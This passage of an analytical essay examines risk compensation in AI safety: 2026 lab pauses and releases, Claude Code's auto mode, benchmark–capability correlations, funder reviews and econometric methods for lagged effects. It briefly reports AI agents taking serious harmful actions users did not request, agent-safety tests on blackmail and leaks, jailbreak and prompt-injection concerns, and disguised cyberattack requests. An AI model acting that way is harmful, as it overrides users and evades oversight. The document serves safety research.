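Most of the pauses with known dates lasted two to six weeks. The lag between finishing the safeguards and releasing the model is much shorter, because developers spend most of a pause building the safeguards. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on a Tuesday and released the model that Thursday. The lab in the earlier worked example took three years to make half its response, and was safer in the meantime. With a release rule there may be no such safer period, because the stronger system is already built when the safeguard is ready.

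A second, slower response may follow. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at launch and planned to widen access later. It also expected the first safeguards to cause more friction than it intended in the long run. If it loosens those safeguards as it gains confidence, some of the response will come months after the release.

### Did the safeguards cause the restarts?

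A restart counts as risk compensation only if the company would have waited longer without the safeguard. The dates don't show whether OpenAI would have waited longer to release Astra. If it would have kept Astra back indefinitely, the release and all of its risk resulted from the safeguards. If it would have released Astra in September anyway, the safeguards lowered the risk and the release offset none of that benefit.

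The companies had other reasons to stop and start when they did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both were preparing to go public, so a pause could delay products at an awkward time or help a company look responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that its new controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI may already have been planning some of those controls.

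Rivalry could also end a pause. While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants in a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent did. A lab that behaved like them would restart mainly because its competitor hadn't stopped, rather than because it had finished a safeguard.

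It is also hard to tell whether total risk rose or fell when Astra replaced the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through was about a fifth of Sol's. But Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so each request that gets through could do more damage. The tests don't show whether this outweighs the improvement in refusals.

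Neither company can be sure that its safeguards work as well outside tests as in them. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as its July investigation found. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

### Are developers holding back now?

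The 2024 objection to Trammell's model was that developers were giving up little for safety, so there was no restraint for safety work to undo. The 2026 pauses show that developers now give up something. OpenAI stopped valuable training runs, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Anthropic stopped work on new features for months.

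But the objection was about *meaningful* restraint, and most of the completed pauses were short. A lab that pauses for four weeks falls roughly four weeks behind. By finishing the safeguard, it can recover those four weeks and avoid further delay, so any compensation can only be small unless the pause would otherwise have lasted much longer.

Shelving a finished model is stronger restraint, because a new safeguard could later let the developer release the whole model. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example. The Next Web also mentions a model that Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to ship, but that may be for commercial reasons. The pauses show that some developers are holding back, but they are weak evidence that developers are far below the capability they would choose if safety were no concern.

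### How much freedom users give AI agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it originally asked for permission before each action, but users could let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked without stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The time rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release, so Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause.

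Users also seem to give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from the same study that new users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. If that is right, the increase in automatic approval overstates how much less carefully experienced users were supervising.

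The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so none had used the product for more than about five months. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day. Such heavy users are unlikely to be typical, and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also notes, in the study's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some people may simply have changed the default settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product.

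As in the trials of driving automation, these people were responding to their own experience, and their response can't be timed from the introduction of a new safety measure. The data therefore suggests that trust can build within months, but doesn't show how long people take to respond to a particular safeguard.

#### A safeguard that became the default

Auto mode is a much closer example of a response to a safeguard. It sends each action to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve it, so Claude can work for much longer without interruption. The classifier is a program that tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reported Anthropic's safety tests and announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans a week later. An update dated 22 October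 extended the planned change to most Claude apps.

Some customers had been using auto mode since at least mid-May, so the new default came at least three months after the safeguard. Anthropic changed the default for users who had never changed their settings, so they did not have to come to trust the safeguard first.

The main test involved 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so their attention faded within a single session. However, they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users.

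Going by these figures, people using auto mode would have to expose themselves to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11% it missed. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

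Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In the same announcement, the company reports that auto mode users on its business plans submitted about 25% more code changes.

Those figures give a rough estimate of the compensation ratio, r. Per 1,000 flagged sessions, auto mode would cut the number with serious harm from 63 to 24. If 25% more code changes meant 25% more flagged sessions, the number with serious harm would rise from 24 to 30, and r would be 6/39, or about 0.15. But the number of code changes is a poor measure of exposure to harm, and the 25% increase may partly reflect the most productive teams adopting auto mode sooner. The flagged sessions may not be comparable either,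 since people probably use the two modes for different kinds of work.

Many users had also removed the manual checks before auto mode became the default. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. For someone who had turned off every check, switching to auto mode gives the agent less freedom. Gusto, which adopted auto mode, said that constant requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Convenience may therefore explain much of the move towards autonomy, whatever users believe about safety.

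Neither the pauses nor the user data measures accident probability. Users' largest response to auto mode could be to change the work they give Claude. Anthropic says the mode makes it more practical to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks, but its figures don't show whether people also start giving Claude access to more important systems.

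## What does a short evaluation of safety work miss?

An evaluation can measure a safeguard correctly and still miss people's response to it. The study may end before they respond, or its design may exclude their response.

In the worked example, the safeguard cuts the hazard index from 0.5 to 0.4. The lab's response then raises it towards 0.6, with half of that rise complete after three years. The table shows what perfectly accurate studies of different lengths would find.

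| Length of study | Average share of the response completed | Average hazard index | Average compared with 0.5 | Final year alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 0.42 | 16% lower | 16% lower |
| 5 years | 41% | 0.48 | 4% lower | 6% higher |
| 10 years | 61% | 0.52 | 4% higher | 16% higher |
| Long run | 100% | 0.60 | 20% higher | 20% higher |

Each average is the share in the second column times the eventual offset of 0.2, plus the direct effect of −0.1. In the first year the lab has hardly responded, so the offset averages 0.02 and the index averages 0.08 lower than without the safeguard, which is 16% of 0.5. Over five years the average offset is 0.08, which cancels about four fifths of the direct effect. Over ten years it is 0.12, which is larger than the direct effect.

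The average always includes the safer early years, so it approaches the long-run figure slowly. After twenty years, a study would still show an increase of only 11%.

The five-year result is probably the easiest to misread, because readers may wrongly expect the next five years to be similar. The lab's total risk over the first five years is lower, but its current risk has been above the old level since year 3.

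With a compensation ratio of 0.6, the index is 19% lower over one year and 13% lower over ten, but only 8% lower in the long run.

### Designs that leave out the response

Some studies would miss the response however long they ran. The most common design in AI safety is probably to test one model with and without a safeguard. In the worked example, such a test compares an index of 0.4 with one of 0.5 and finds a 20% reduction. Repeating the test twelve years later would give the same result, because the model hasn't changed. This is the case in *Notes on risk compensation* where the lab fixes its capability first, so more safety work can only help.

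Testing the lab's newest model doesn't solve the problem. Once C has reached 15, the index is 15/25 = 0.6 with the safeguard and 15/20 = 0.75 without it, which is again a 20% reduction. The long-run effect is the difference between the larger system with the safeguard and the smaller system the lab would otherwise have run, so a test of either system alone can't measure it.

#### Adjusting for use

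Analysts often divide accidents by miles driven or claims decided, so that a growing business doesn't look like a more dangerous one. But if the safeguard caused the growth, the division removes the response they should be looking for.

The insurer's AI system got 20 of 10,000 claims badly wrong each month until a second check halved the failure rate. Suppose the managers would have raised the workload to 15,000 claims without the check, but raised it to 30,000 because of the check. The system then gets 30 claims badly wrong each month, the same number as it would have at 15,000 claims without the check, so the true effect is zero. An analyst who adjusts for the number of claims will report that failures fell by half, and one who compares the monthly totals before and after will report that they rose by half. The correct adjustment removes only the 5,000 claims that the managers would have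 added anyway, if the analyst can find out how many those were.

#### Comparison groups that also respond

A comparison group could show how much growth would have happened anyway, but only if the safeguard doesn't affect that group too. Suppose a second lab, identical to the first, hears about the safeguard but doesn't receive it. It expands at the same pace as the first lab because it expects to have the safeguard soon or doesn't want to fall behind. The second lab's index rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the first lab's ends at 0.6. A study comparing them would find a 20% benefit in every year, even though both labs ended up more dangerous. If the second lab adopted the safeguard too, the study would find no effect.

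Published research reaches every lab at about the same time, so an unaffected comparison group may be hard to find in AI.

People can also serve as their own comparison group, with similar problems. In the first group of the Volvo trial, distraction rose over the month by 13.1 percentage points with the driving automation and by 4.7 points in manual driving. Subtracting the manual increase removes over a third of the increase seen with automation. This is right if the drivers had relaxed in a borrowed car, but it understates the automation's effect if getting used to it had made them careless in general.

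### Too few accidents to count

Even a well-designed study may not see enough accidents. Suppose that 1.0% of systems have an accident each year without a safeguard and 0.8% have one with it. The usual formula for the number of system-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.008 × 0.992) / (0.010 − 0.008)² ≈ 35,000.

A system-year is one system in use for one year. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 35,000 system-years in each group, researchers would expect about 350 accidents without the safeguard and 280 with it. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 25, so a study of this size would usually detect a gap of 70.

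If accidents were ten times rarer, the study would need about ten times as many system-years. The formula also assumes that systems fail independently. Thousands of copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so researchers would learn much less from them than from thousands of different systems.

A longer study captures more of the response, but the effect it has to detect may be smaller. In the worked example, the average accident risk over five years is only 4% below the starting level. Distinguishing a risk of 1.0% a year from 0.96% would take about 950,000 system-years per group. A study of ordinary size would most likely find no significant difference, and people could take that as proof that the safeguard was useless or that the lab had fully compensated for it.

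These numbers are hard to reach even where accidents are common. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of workplace safety measures. They cite a survey in which 2.9% of workers in the European Union had an accident in a year. By the same formula, detecting a 20% fall from that level in one year takes about 12,000 workers per group. The review gives the number of individual participants for 59 measures. Two national measures account for 99% of those people, and the other 57 had about 5,300 each on average. (Riskier jobs or longer studies need fewer people.)

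Because accidents are rare, researchers count something more frequent. Dyreborg and colleagues, for example, accepted studies that used a "relevant proxy" for injuries. In AI, the proxy is often the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, or of dangerous commands that a filter blocks. Researchers usually measure these in tests where people can't change how they use the system, so the results reflect only the direct effect of the safety work. A monthly count of near misses in real use could also reflect how people change their behavior in response.

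### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. They warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

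They also suggest accounting for real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Multiplying gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate.

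An estimate that weights each request by how common it is comes closer to accident probability than a refusal rate does. But those frequencies come from past conversations. If a safer model attracts more dangerous requests, the estimate will be too low until someone collects new conversations.

#### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Comparing a developer's new model with its old one allows for changes in capability, but the benchmark may record those changes as an improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability. The table gives some of the correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

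| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
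| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Suppose a new safeguard leads a lab to release a more capable model. That model will probably do better on TruthfulQA, so anyone tracking this benchmark would mistake the added capability for added safety. The same model will probably look less safe on WMDP. The lab's choice of benchmark could therefore determine whether its safety record appears to improve.

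Ren and colleagues want benchmarks that separate safety from capability. They discuss two practices for doing this, holding the model constant and controlling for capability, and complain that researchers tend to abandon them once a benchmark becomes popular. Both are good ways to check whether a safety technique does anything beyond making a model more capable. But they also remove the capability response, so a study that follows them strictly can't estimate the long-run effect on accidents.

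More recent work partly supports this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The results held for models from before and after October 2024. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently.

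The link with capability is much less regular for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour on other tests. In about 20 models, knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they extended the two safety tests to about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers also differed in safety, so capability alone doesn't determine how safe a model is.

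Small samples make such correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

The AgentHarm benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did poorly on the knowledge tests, had the best AgentHarm score of those 18 models. On another benchmark, it classified only 4% of harmless records as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, so a more capable successor could score worse without being any more likely to attempt harmful tasks.

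### System cards

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, compared how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor refused disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The comparison did not hold capability constant, since Astra is the more capable model, but it used refusal rates per request, which in effect adjusts for use. OpenAI also ran the tests around the time of the launch, before customers could respond to the new safeguards, so the results could not include any such response.

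According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, but it correlates more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a higher score in the next system card could mean less bias or better reasoning.

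### Funders' reviews

Funders often track outcomes over several years, but usually only those of the people they funded. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* reviews a programme that has given experts money to distribute to AI safety projects since 2023. Its main example is a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a new research organisation that later merged with another, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant.

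Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates a rate of return on funding for Timaeus. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the large grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, so Manifund values its original stake at $7.6 million.

Manifund's three-year calculation would give the same return whether the research had lowered accident risk, raised it or left it unchanged. The return also depends on how much money is available. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in donations from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, for 2025, and an expected $1 billion for 2026. If funders are giving more because AI has become more dangerous, the calculated return may rise along with the risk.

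Manifund argues that a few big successes can prove the value of the whole programme, because most of the benefit comes from a few grants. This holds if the other grants had no effect, but if some of them raised accident risk, the successes alone don't show that the programme reduced it.

MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, reports 446 fellows, over 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations in four years, and says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, and describes their views of how much the fellowship helped them as "not a controlled estimate". An earlier review by MATS listed two alumni whose work at Anthropic included pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. That work contributed directly to capability, but it doesn't show whether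 labs responded to the alumni's safety research.

A better comparison group wouldn't fix these reviews. If a funder compared the researchers it supported with those it rejected, the comparison would miss the labs' response, because the same labs would read both groups' papers.

Some funding decisions rest on judgement instead of measured results. *Closing the LTFF*, which announces the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a new funding round in which evaluators rank the projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. An evaluator could account for risk compensation, but a ranking alone doesn't show whether anyone did.

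### When a short study is accurate or too pessimistic

A short study estimates the long-run effect well if people barely respond to the safety work. With a compensation ratio of 0.1, the highest that Evans estimated for seat-belt laws, the index for the lab in the worked example would be 20% lower in a one-year study and 18% lower in the long run. Few real studies are precise enough to detect that difference, and a longer study would give unrelated changes more time to distort the result.

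A short evaluation also comes closer to the long-run effect when the lab responds quickly. If the lab made half its response within a month instead of three years, the one-year average would be 15% above the starting level, close to the long-run increase of 20%.

Short studies can also underestimate the effect of safety work, because people take time to adopt it. Suppose a technique cuts the index by 20% for every developer that uses it, half of the eventual adopters have it after three years, and nobody responds by taking more risk. An average of 11% of the eventual adopters have the technique during the first year, so a one-year study of the industry would measure a fall of 2%. A ten-year study would measure a fall of 12%, compared with 20% in the long run.

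Dyreborg and colleagues note a similar delay in workplaces, which varies with the kind of measure and the setting. They also found that engineering changes, such as guards on machines, prevented more injuries when they worked without anyone deciding to use them. Most AI safety research lacks this advantage because each developer has to choose to adopt it. A one-year evaluation of the early research on training from human feedback, for example, would have ended years before ChatGPT came out, so it would have missed the benefit to ChatGPT's users and any response by the labs.

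If adoption and compensation are both slow, a one-year study misses most of the benefit from adoption and most of the added risk from compensation. It will find an effect close to zero, whether the long-run effect is a large benefit or a large harm.

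## Can past records reveal the long-run effect?

Researchers can study an old safety measure that people have already had time to respond to, instead of waiting years to see how they respond to a new one. They then have to separate that response from everything else that happened in those years. Economists and political scientists have several methods for this, but safety work often violates the assumptions behind them.

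### Regression on past values

A regression finds the numbers that make an equation fit a set of records as closely as possible. To separate immediate effects from delayed ones, the equation can include last year's values as well as this year's:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b0·x(t) + b1·x(t−1).

Suppose researchers have yearly records of the lab in the worked example. Let y(t) be the hazard index in year t minus its old level of 0.5, and let x(t) be 1 if the safeguard is in place that year and 0 if it isn't. The safeguard has an immediate effect, b0, and a further effect, b1, that begins a year later. The coefficient a is the share of last year's y that carries over into this year.

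The lab's records fit a = 0.794, b0 = −0.100 and b1 = 0.121. In the year the safeguard arrives, y is −0.100. A year later it is 0.794 × (−0.100) − 0.100 + 0.121 = −0.058, so over 40% of the initial benefit has gone. In the long run y stops changing, which means that y(t) and y(t−1) are the same number. The equation becomes y = a·y + b0 + b1, and solving it gives

long-run effect = (b0 + b1)/(1 − a) = 0.021/0.206 ≈ +0.10.

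The regression can therefore estimate a long-run effect even if the records end before the lab has finished responding. But because it extrapolates, a small error early on can change the answer completely. The table shows what happens if the regression estimates b1 as 0.091 instead of 0.121.

| Years after the measure | Effect if b1 = 0.121 | Effect if b1 = 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
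| 1 | −0.058 | −0.088 |
| 3 | +0.001 | −0.072 |
| 6 | +0.051 | −0.058 |
| 12 | +0.089 | −0.047 |
| Long run | +0.102 | −0.044 |

After one year the two estimates differ by only 0.03, but in the long run they differ by almost 0.15 and have opposite signs. Dividing by 1 − a makes any error in b0 + b1 nearly five times as large. If the response half-life were ten years instead of three, the division would make the error about 15 times as large, so the method is least reliable for slow responses.

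De Boef and Keele, in *Taking Time Seriously*, explain how to calculate the long-run effect's standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. If b0 + b1 had a standard error of 0.015 and a were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the lab's long-run effect would run from −0.04 to +0.24.

They also tested the method on simulated data with 249 observations. The true long-run effect was 3.00, and their estimates were between 3.06 and 3.12, with a standard error of 0.18. That is easily precise enough to determine the sign of the effect, but a yearly record of that length would have to start in the 1770s. Their simulated x also changed all the time, whereas a lab introduces a safeguard once, so x(t) and x(t−1) differ in only one year and the estimate of b0 depends on a single observation.

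Analysts with short records may drop b1 to simplify the equation. The long-run effect is then b0/(1 − a), which always has the same sign as b0, so the regression can't show that a measure helps at first and does harm later. De Boef and Keele reviewed 73 political science articles that used this general kind of regression, and over 85% had not tested whether their simplifications were valid. But keeping every term makes it easier to overfit a short record. *Erratum for Keele, Linn and Webb (2016)* argues that many political science records are too short for the usual tests to detect much, and that analysts often overfit them.

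De Boef and Keele also warn that an equation is probably wrong if it gives effects of opposite signs at different lags. That may be good advice in politics, but compensation of more than 100% would produce this pattern.

### Estimating each year separately

Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, proposed a method that doesn't extrapolate. Researchers run one regression for the effect after one year, another for the effect after two years, and so on:

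y(t+h) = θ(h)·x(t) + controls.

Now x(t) is 1 only in the year a measure begins, and θ(h) is its effect h years later. The controls are usually earlier values of y and of other variables that influence it. In the worked example, accurate estimates would be −0.06 after one year, zero after three and +0.05 after six. The estimates don't have to follow a smooth curve, so the method can also handle a lab that changes nothing for three years and then jumps to a much larger system.

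Local projections are still valid only if, after applying the controls, the timing of a measure is unrelated to other causes of later risk. They also require many measures old enough for their later effects to have been observed. With 20 yearly observations and one year of controls, 18 observations are available for estimating the effect after one year, nine for the effect after ten years, and none for the effect after 25.

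*Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with vector autoregressions, which extrapolate much as the lagged equation does. In four well-known applications, on monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology, the two methods often gave quite different estimates of effects more than a year away. The vector autoregressions usually had much smaller standard errors, but these can be misleading. In one calculation with 100 observations, a model that missed something explaining just 1% of the leftover variation could still give an estimate that was wrong by more than twice its reported standard error.

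Extrapolation may still give the better guess on average. *Local Projections vs. VARs* (Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2021) tested both methods on thousands of simulated economies. Local projections had less bias, but their estimates for distant dates varied so much that Li and colleagues favoured methods that accept some bias, unless avoiding bias is the overwhelming concern. Montiel Olea and colleagues accept this result but still recommend local projections, because the method's reported uncertainty is more trustworthy. Local projections therefore seem the better choice for deciding whether a safety measure eventually does harm. A narrow interval on the wrong side of zero could lead people to abandon a good measure or keep a bad one, which is worse than getting a wide interval that includes zero.

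### Comparing early and late adopters

When places or firms adopt a measure at different dates, those that haven't adopted it yet can show what would have happened without it. Georgic and Klaiber's levee study made a related comparison between areas with and without new levees.

*How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this design. The first is that without the measure, outcomes in all the groups would have changed in parallel, even if they started at different levels. The second is that nobody changes their behaviour before the measure arrives. Both are doubtful for AI labs, because the first labs to adopt a safeguard may be the ones growing fastest, and a lab that expects a safeguard may expand early.

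Expanding before a safeguard arrives can badly distort the result, because some common versions of the method use the year just before adoption as the baseline. In the earlier example of anticipation, the lab's index rose from 0.5 to 0.59 while it waited, then fell to 0.47 when the safeguard arrived. A researcher using the final year of waiting as the baseline would find a fall of 0.12, although the index was only 0.03 below its original level. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) finds that recording the wrong adoption date causes similar problems, because groups that have already begun to respond are counted as unaffected.

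A slow response can also distort comparisons between labs. Suppose one lab adopts the safeguard three years before an identical second lab. In the year after the second lab adopts it, that lab's index falls from 0.5 to 0.441. Over the same year, the first lab's index rises from 0.5 to 0.521 because it is still responding to its own safeguard. A researcher who assumes the second lab's index would have risen by the same amount without the safeguard will find a benefit of 0.079 instead of 0.059.

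*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls this a "forbidden comparison" and describes a method that excludes it. Dube, Girardi and colleagues exclude it in *A Local Projections Approach to Difference-in-Differences* by combining local projections with a rule for choosing "clean" comparison groups.

But no clean comparison groups remain once everyone has adopted the measure. If the last lab adopts the safeguard two years after the first, researchers can track the safeguard's effect for only two years. In the worked example, the index would still be 0.026 below its old level at that point, so even a perfect comparison would miss the later harm. Levees are easier to study in this respect because some floodplains never get one.

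### Two centuries of banking crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, used financial records from 60 countries between 1800 and 2010 to look for a delayed response to low risk. They tested the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that a long calm period encourages people to take more financial risk and so makes a crisis more likely.

They measured risk by volatility, which is how much a country's share prices moved from month to month. They compared each year's volatility with a trend calculated only from earlier years, so that "low" meant low by the standards people were used to. Then they tested whether low volatility over the previous one, two, five or ten years predicted the start of a banking crisis. The full sample had about 3,700 country-years, each being one country observed for one year.

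The overall level of volatility didn't predict crises after controlling for factors such as inflation and government debt, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The table shows how much the estimated probability of a crisis rises when volatility is 1% further below its trend (both figures appear to be in percentage points).

| Years of volatility averaged | Rise in the probability of a crisis |
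|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% |
| 2 | 0.68% |
| 5 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.84% |

Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few calm years before they change their expectations, and that after a much longer time the calm no longer seems unusual. The estimates for five and ten years are similar, so they are only rough evidence for a lag of about five years.

They also found signs of behaviour that could connect calm to crisis. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, lending grew unusually fast after periods of low volatility. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, financial firms took on more debt relative to their own capital. These results make it less likely that the link between calm and crisis is a coincidence.

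However, the link was not statistically significant before 1914, when stock markets mattered less and most banks were partnerships. It also disappeared when Danielsson and colleagues studied 24 OECD countries between 1967 and 2006, whichever of two lists of crises they used. They attribute this to the small number of crises in that sample. A typical OECD country has a banking crisis only once in 37 years, so four decades of good economic data from one country would usually include about one.

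The study doesn't provide a compensation ratio either, because calm markets aren't a safety measure and it doesn't estimate how much harm the calm itself prevented. Something else may have caused both the calm and the lending, although the result held up in many checks, including controls for interest rates and credit. The study is good evidence that a response to low risk can take years to cause harm, but we can't use it to estimate how large such a response would be in another field.

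### When rising capability causes the safety work

Developers often do safety work because they are about to build something more dangerous, as OpenAI did before it released Astra. Safety work and capability then rise together even if the safety work has no effect on capability.

Suppose the lab in the worked example had already decided to raise C from 10 to 15 and introduced the safeguard to prepare. The records would be the same as before: the index would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, then climb to 0.6. The regression would again find a long-run effect of +0.10. But without the safeguard, the index would have reached 15/20 = 0.75, so the true effect is −0.15. Adding more data of the same kind would not correct this mistake, no matter how much was added.

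Economists have the same problem when studying interest rates, because central banks change them in response to the economy. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to control for what the central bank was reacting to and study only the rate changes that this doesn't explain. A study of an AI lab would similarly control for the lab's plans before the safeguard, but not for its capability afterwards, because that includes the response to the safeguard.

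The bias can also make safety work look more effective than it is. If developers add safeguards after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better anyway. Danielsson and colleagues faced a related problem, because a crisis makes share prices volatile. They measured volatility from July to June, leaving a six-month gap before each calendar year in which a crisis might begin.

Small unrelated changes also add up over a long period. If use rises for other reasons and pushes the index up by 0.01 a year, after ten years this increase will have cancelled the safeguard's direct effect of 0.1. Comparing early and late adopters removes this drift only if it affects both groups equally.

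### When the lag itself changes

Even a correct estimate from old records may be a poor guide to the next safety measure. Suppose half of a researcher's past cases had a response half-life of three years, and the other half, from a faster-moving period, had a half-life of one year. With a compensation ratio of 2, current risk would cross over after about 20 months on the average path of these cases. If the next measure had a half-life of one year, the crossover would come after 12 months.

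A faster response also requires more frequent data, since yearly figures would miss a period of benefit that lasted only a month.

The evidence from roads and rivers can't show whether lags shorten as technology speeds up, though it is plausible that they do. Drivers adapt faster than cities in any decade because they have less to build. Danielsson and colleagues show that a relationship between calm and risk-taking can change over time, but they don't show that its lag has shortened. For AI, a few years of records are not enough to distinguish a shorter lag from a stronger response.

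### What an AI dataset would need

To estimate the long-run effect of AI safeguards, researchers would need several kinds of records from the same developers over the same years.

| Record | What it would help to find |
|---|---|
| Harms each month under a fixed definition, including months with none | Accident probability |
| Amount of use, and what the system can do without approval | How freely people use the system |
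| Capability of each system, and the developer's plans before the safeguard | Growth that would have happened anyway |
| Dates when each safeguard was announced, finished and switched on | The lag, and any early response |
| The same information for developers that adopted later or never | A comparison group |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the first relies on submissions from a community of contributors and the second on groups of news articles. Both therefore record the incidents that people hear about.

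*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI Incident Database against better records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of official collision reports. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

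Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though this could have been chance. The total could have stayed flat because people responded to safer cars by driving enough extra miles to cancel out the added safety, or because companies were expanding as planned. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

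Reporting delays make a lag especially hard to measure. The self-driving incidents reached the news an average of 170 days after they happened, longer than any completed pause in AI development in 2026. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official measure of use, so they estimated it from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub. The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and estimated use, they dated the change to March 2022. The apparent lag could differ by about a year depending on which series a researcher used.

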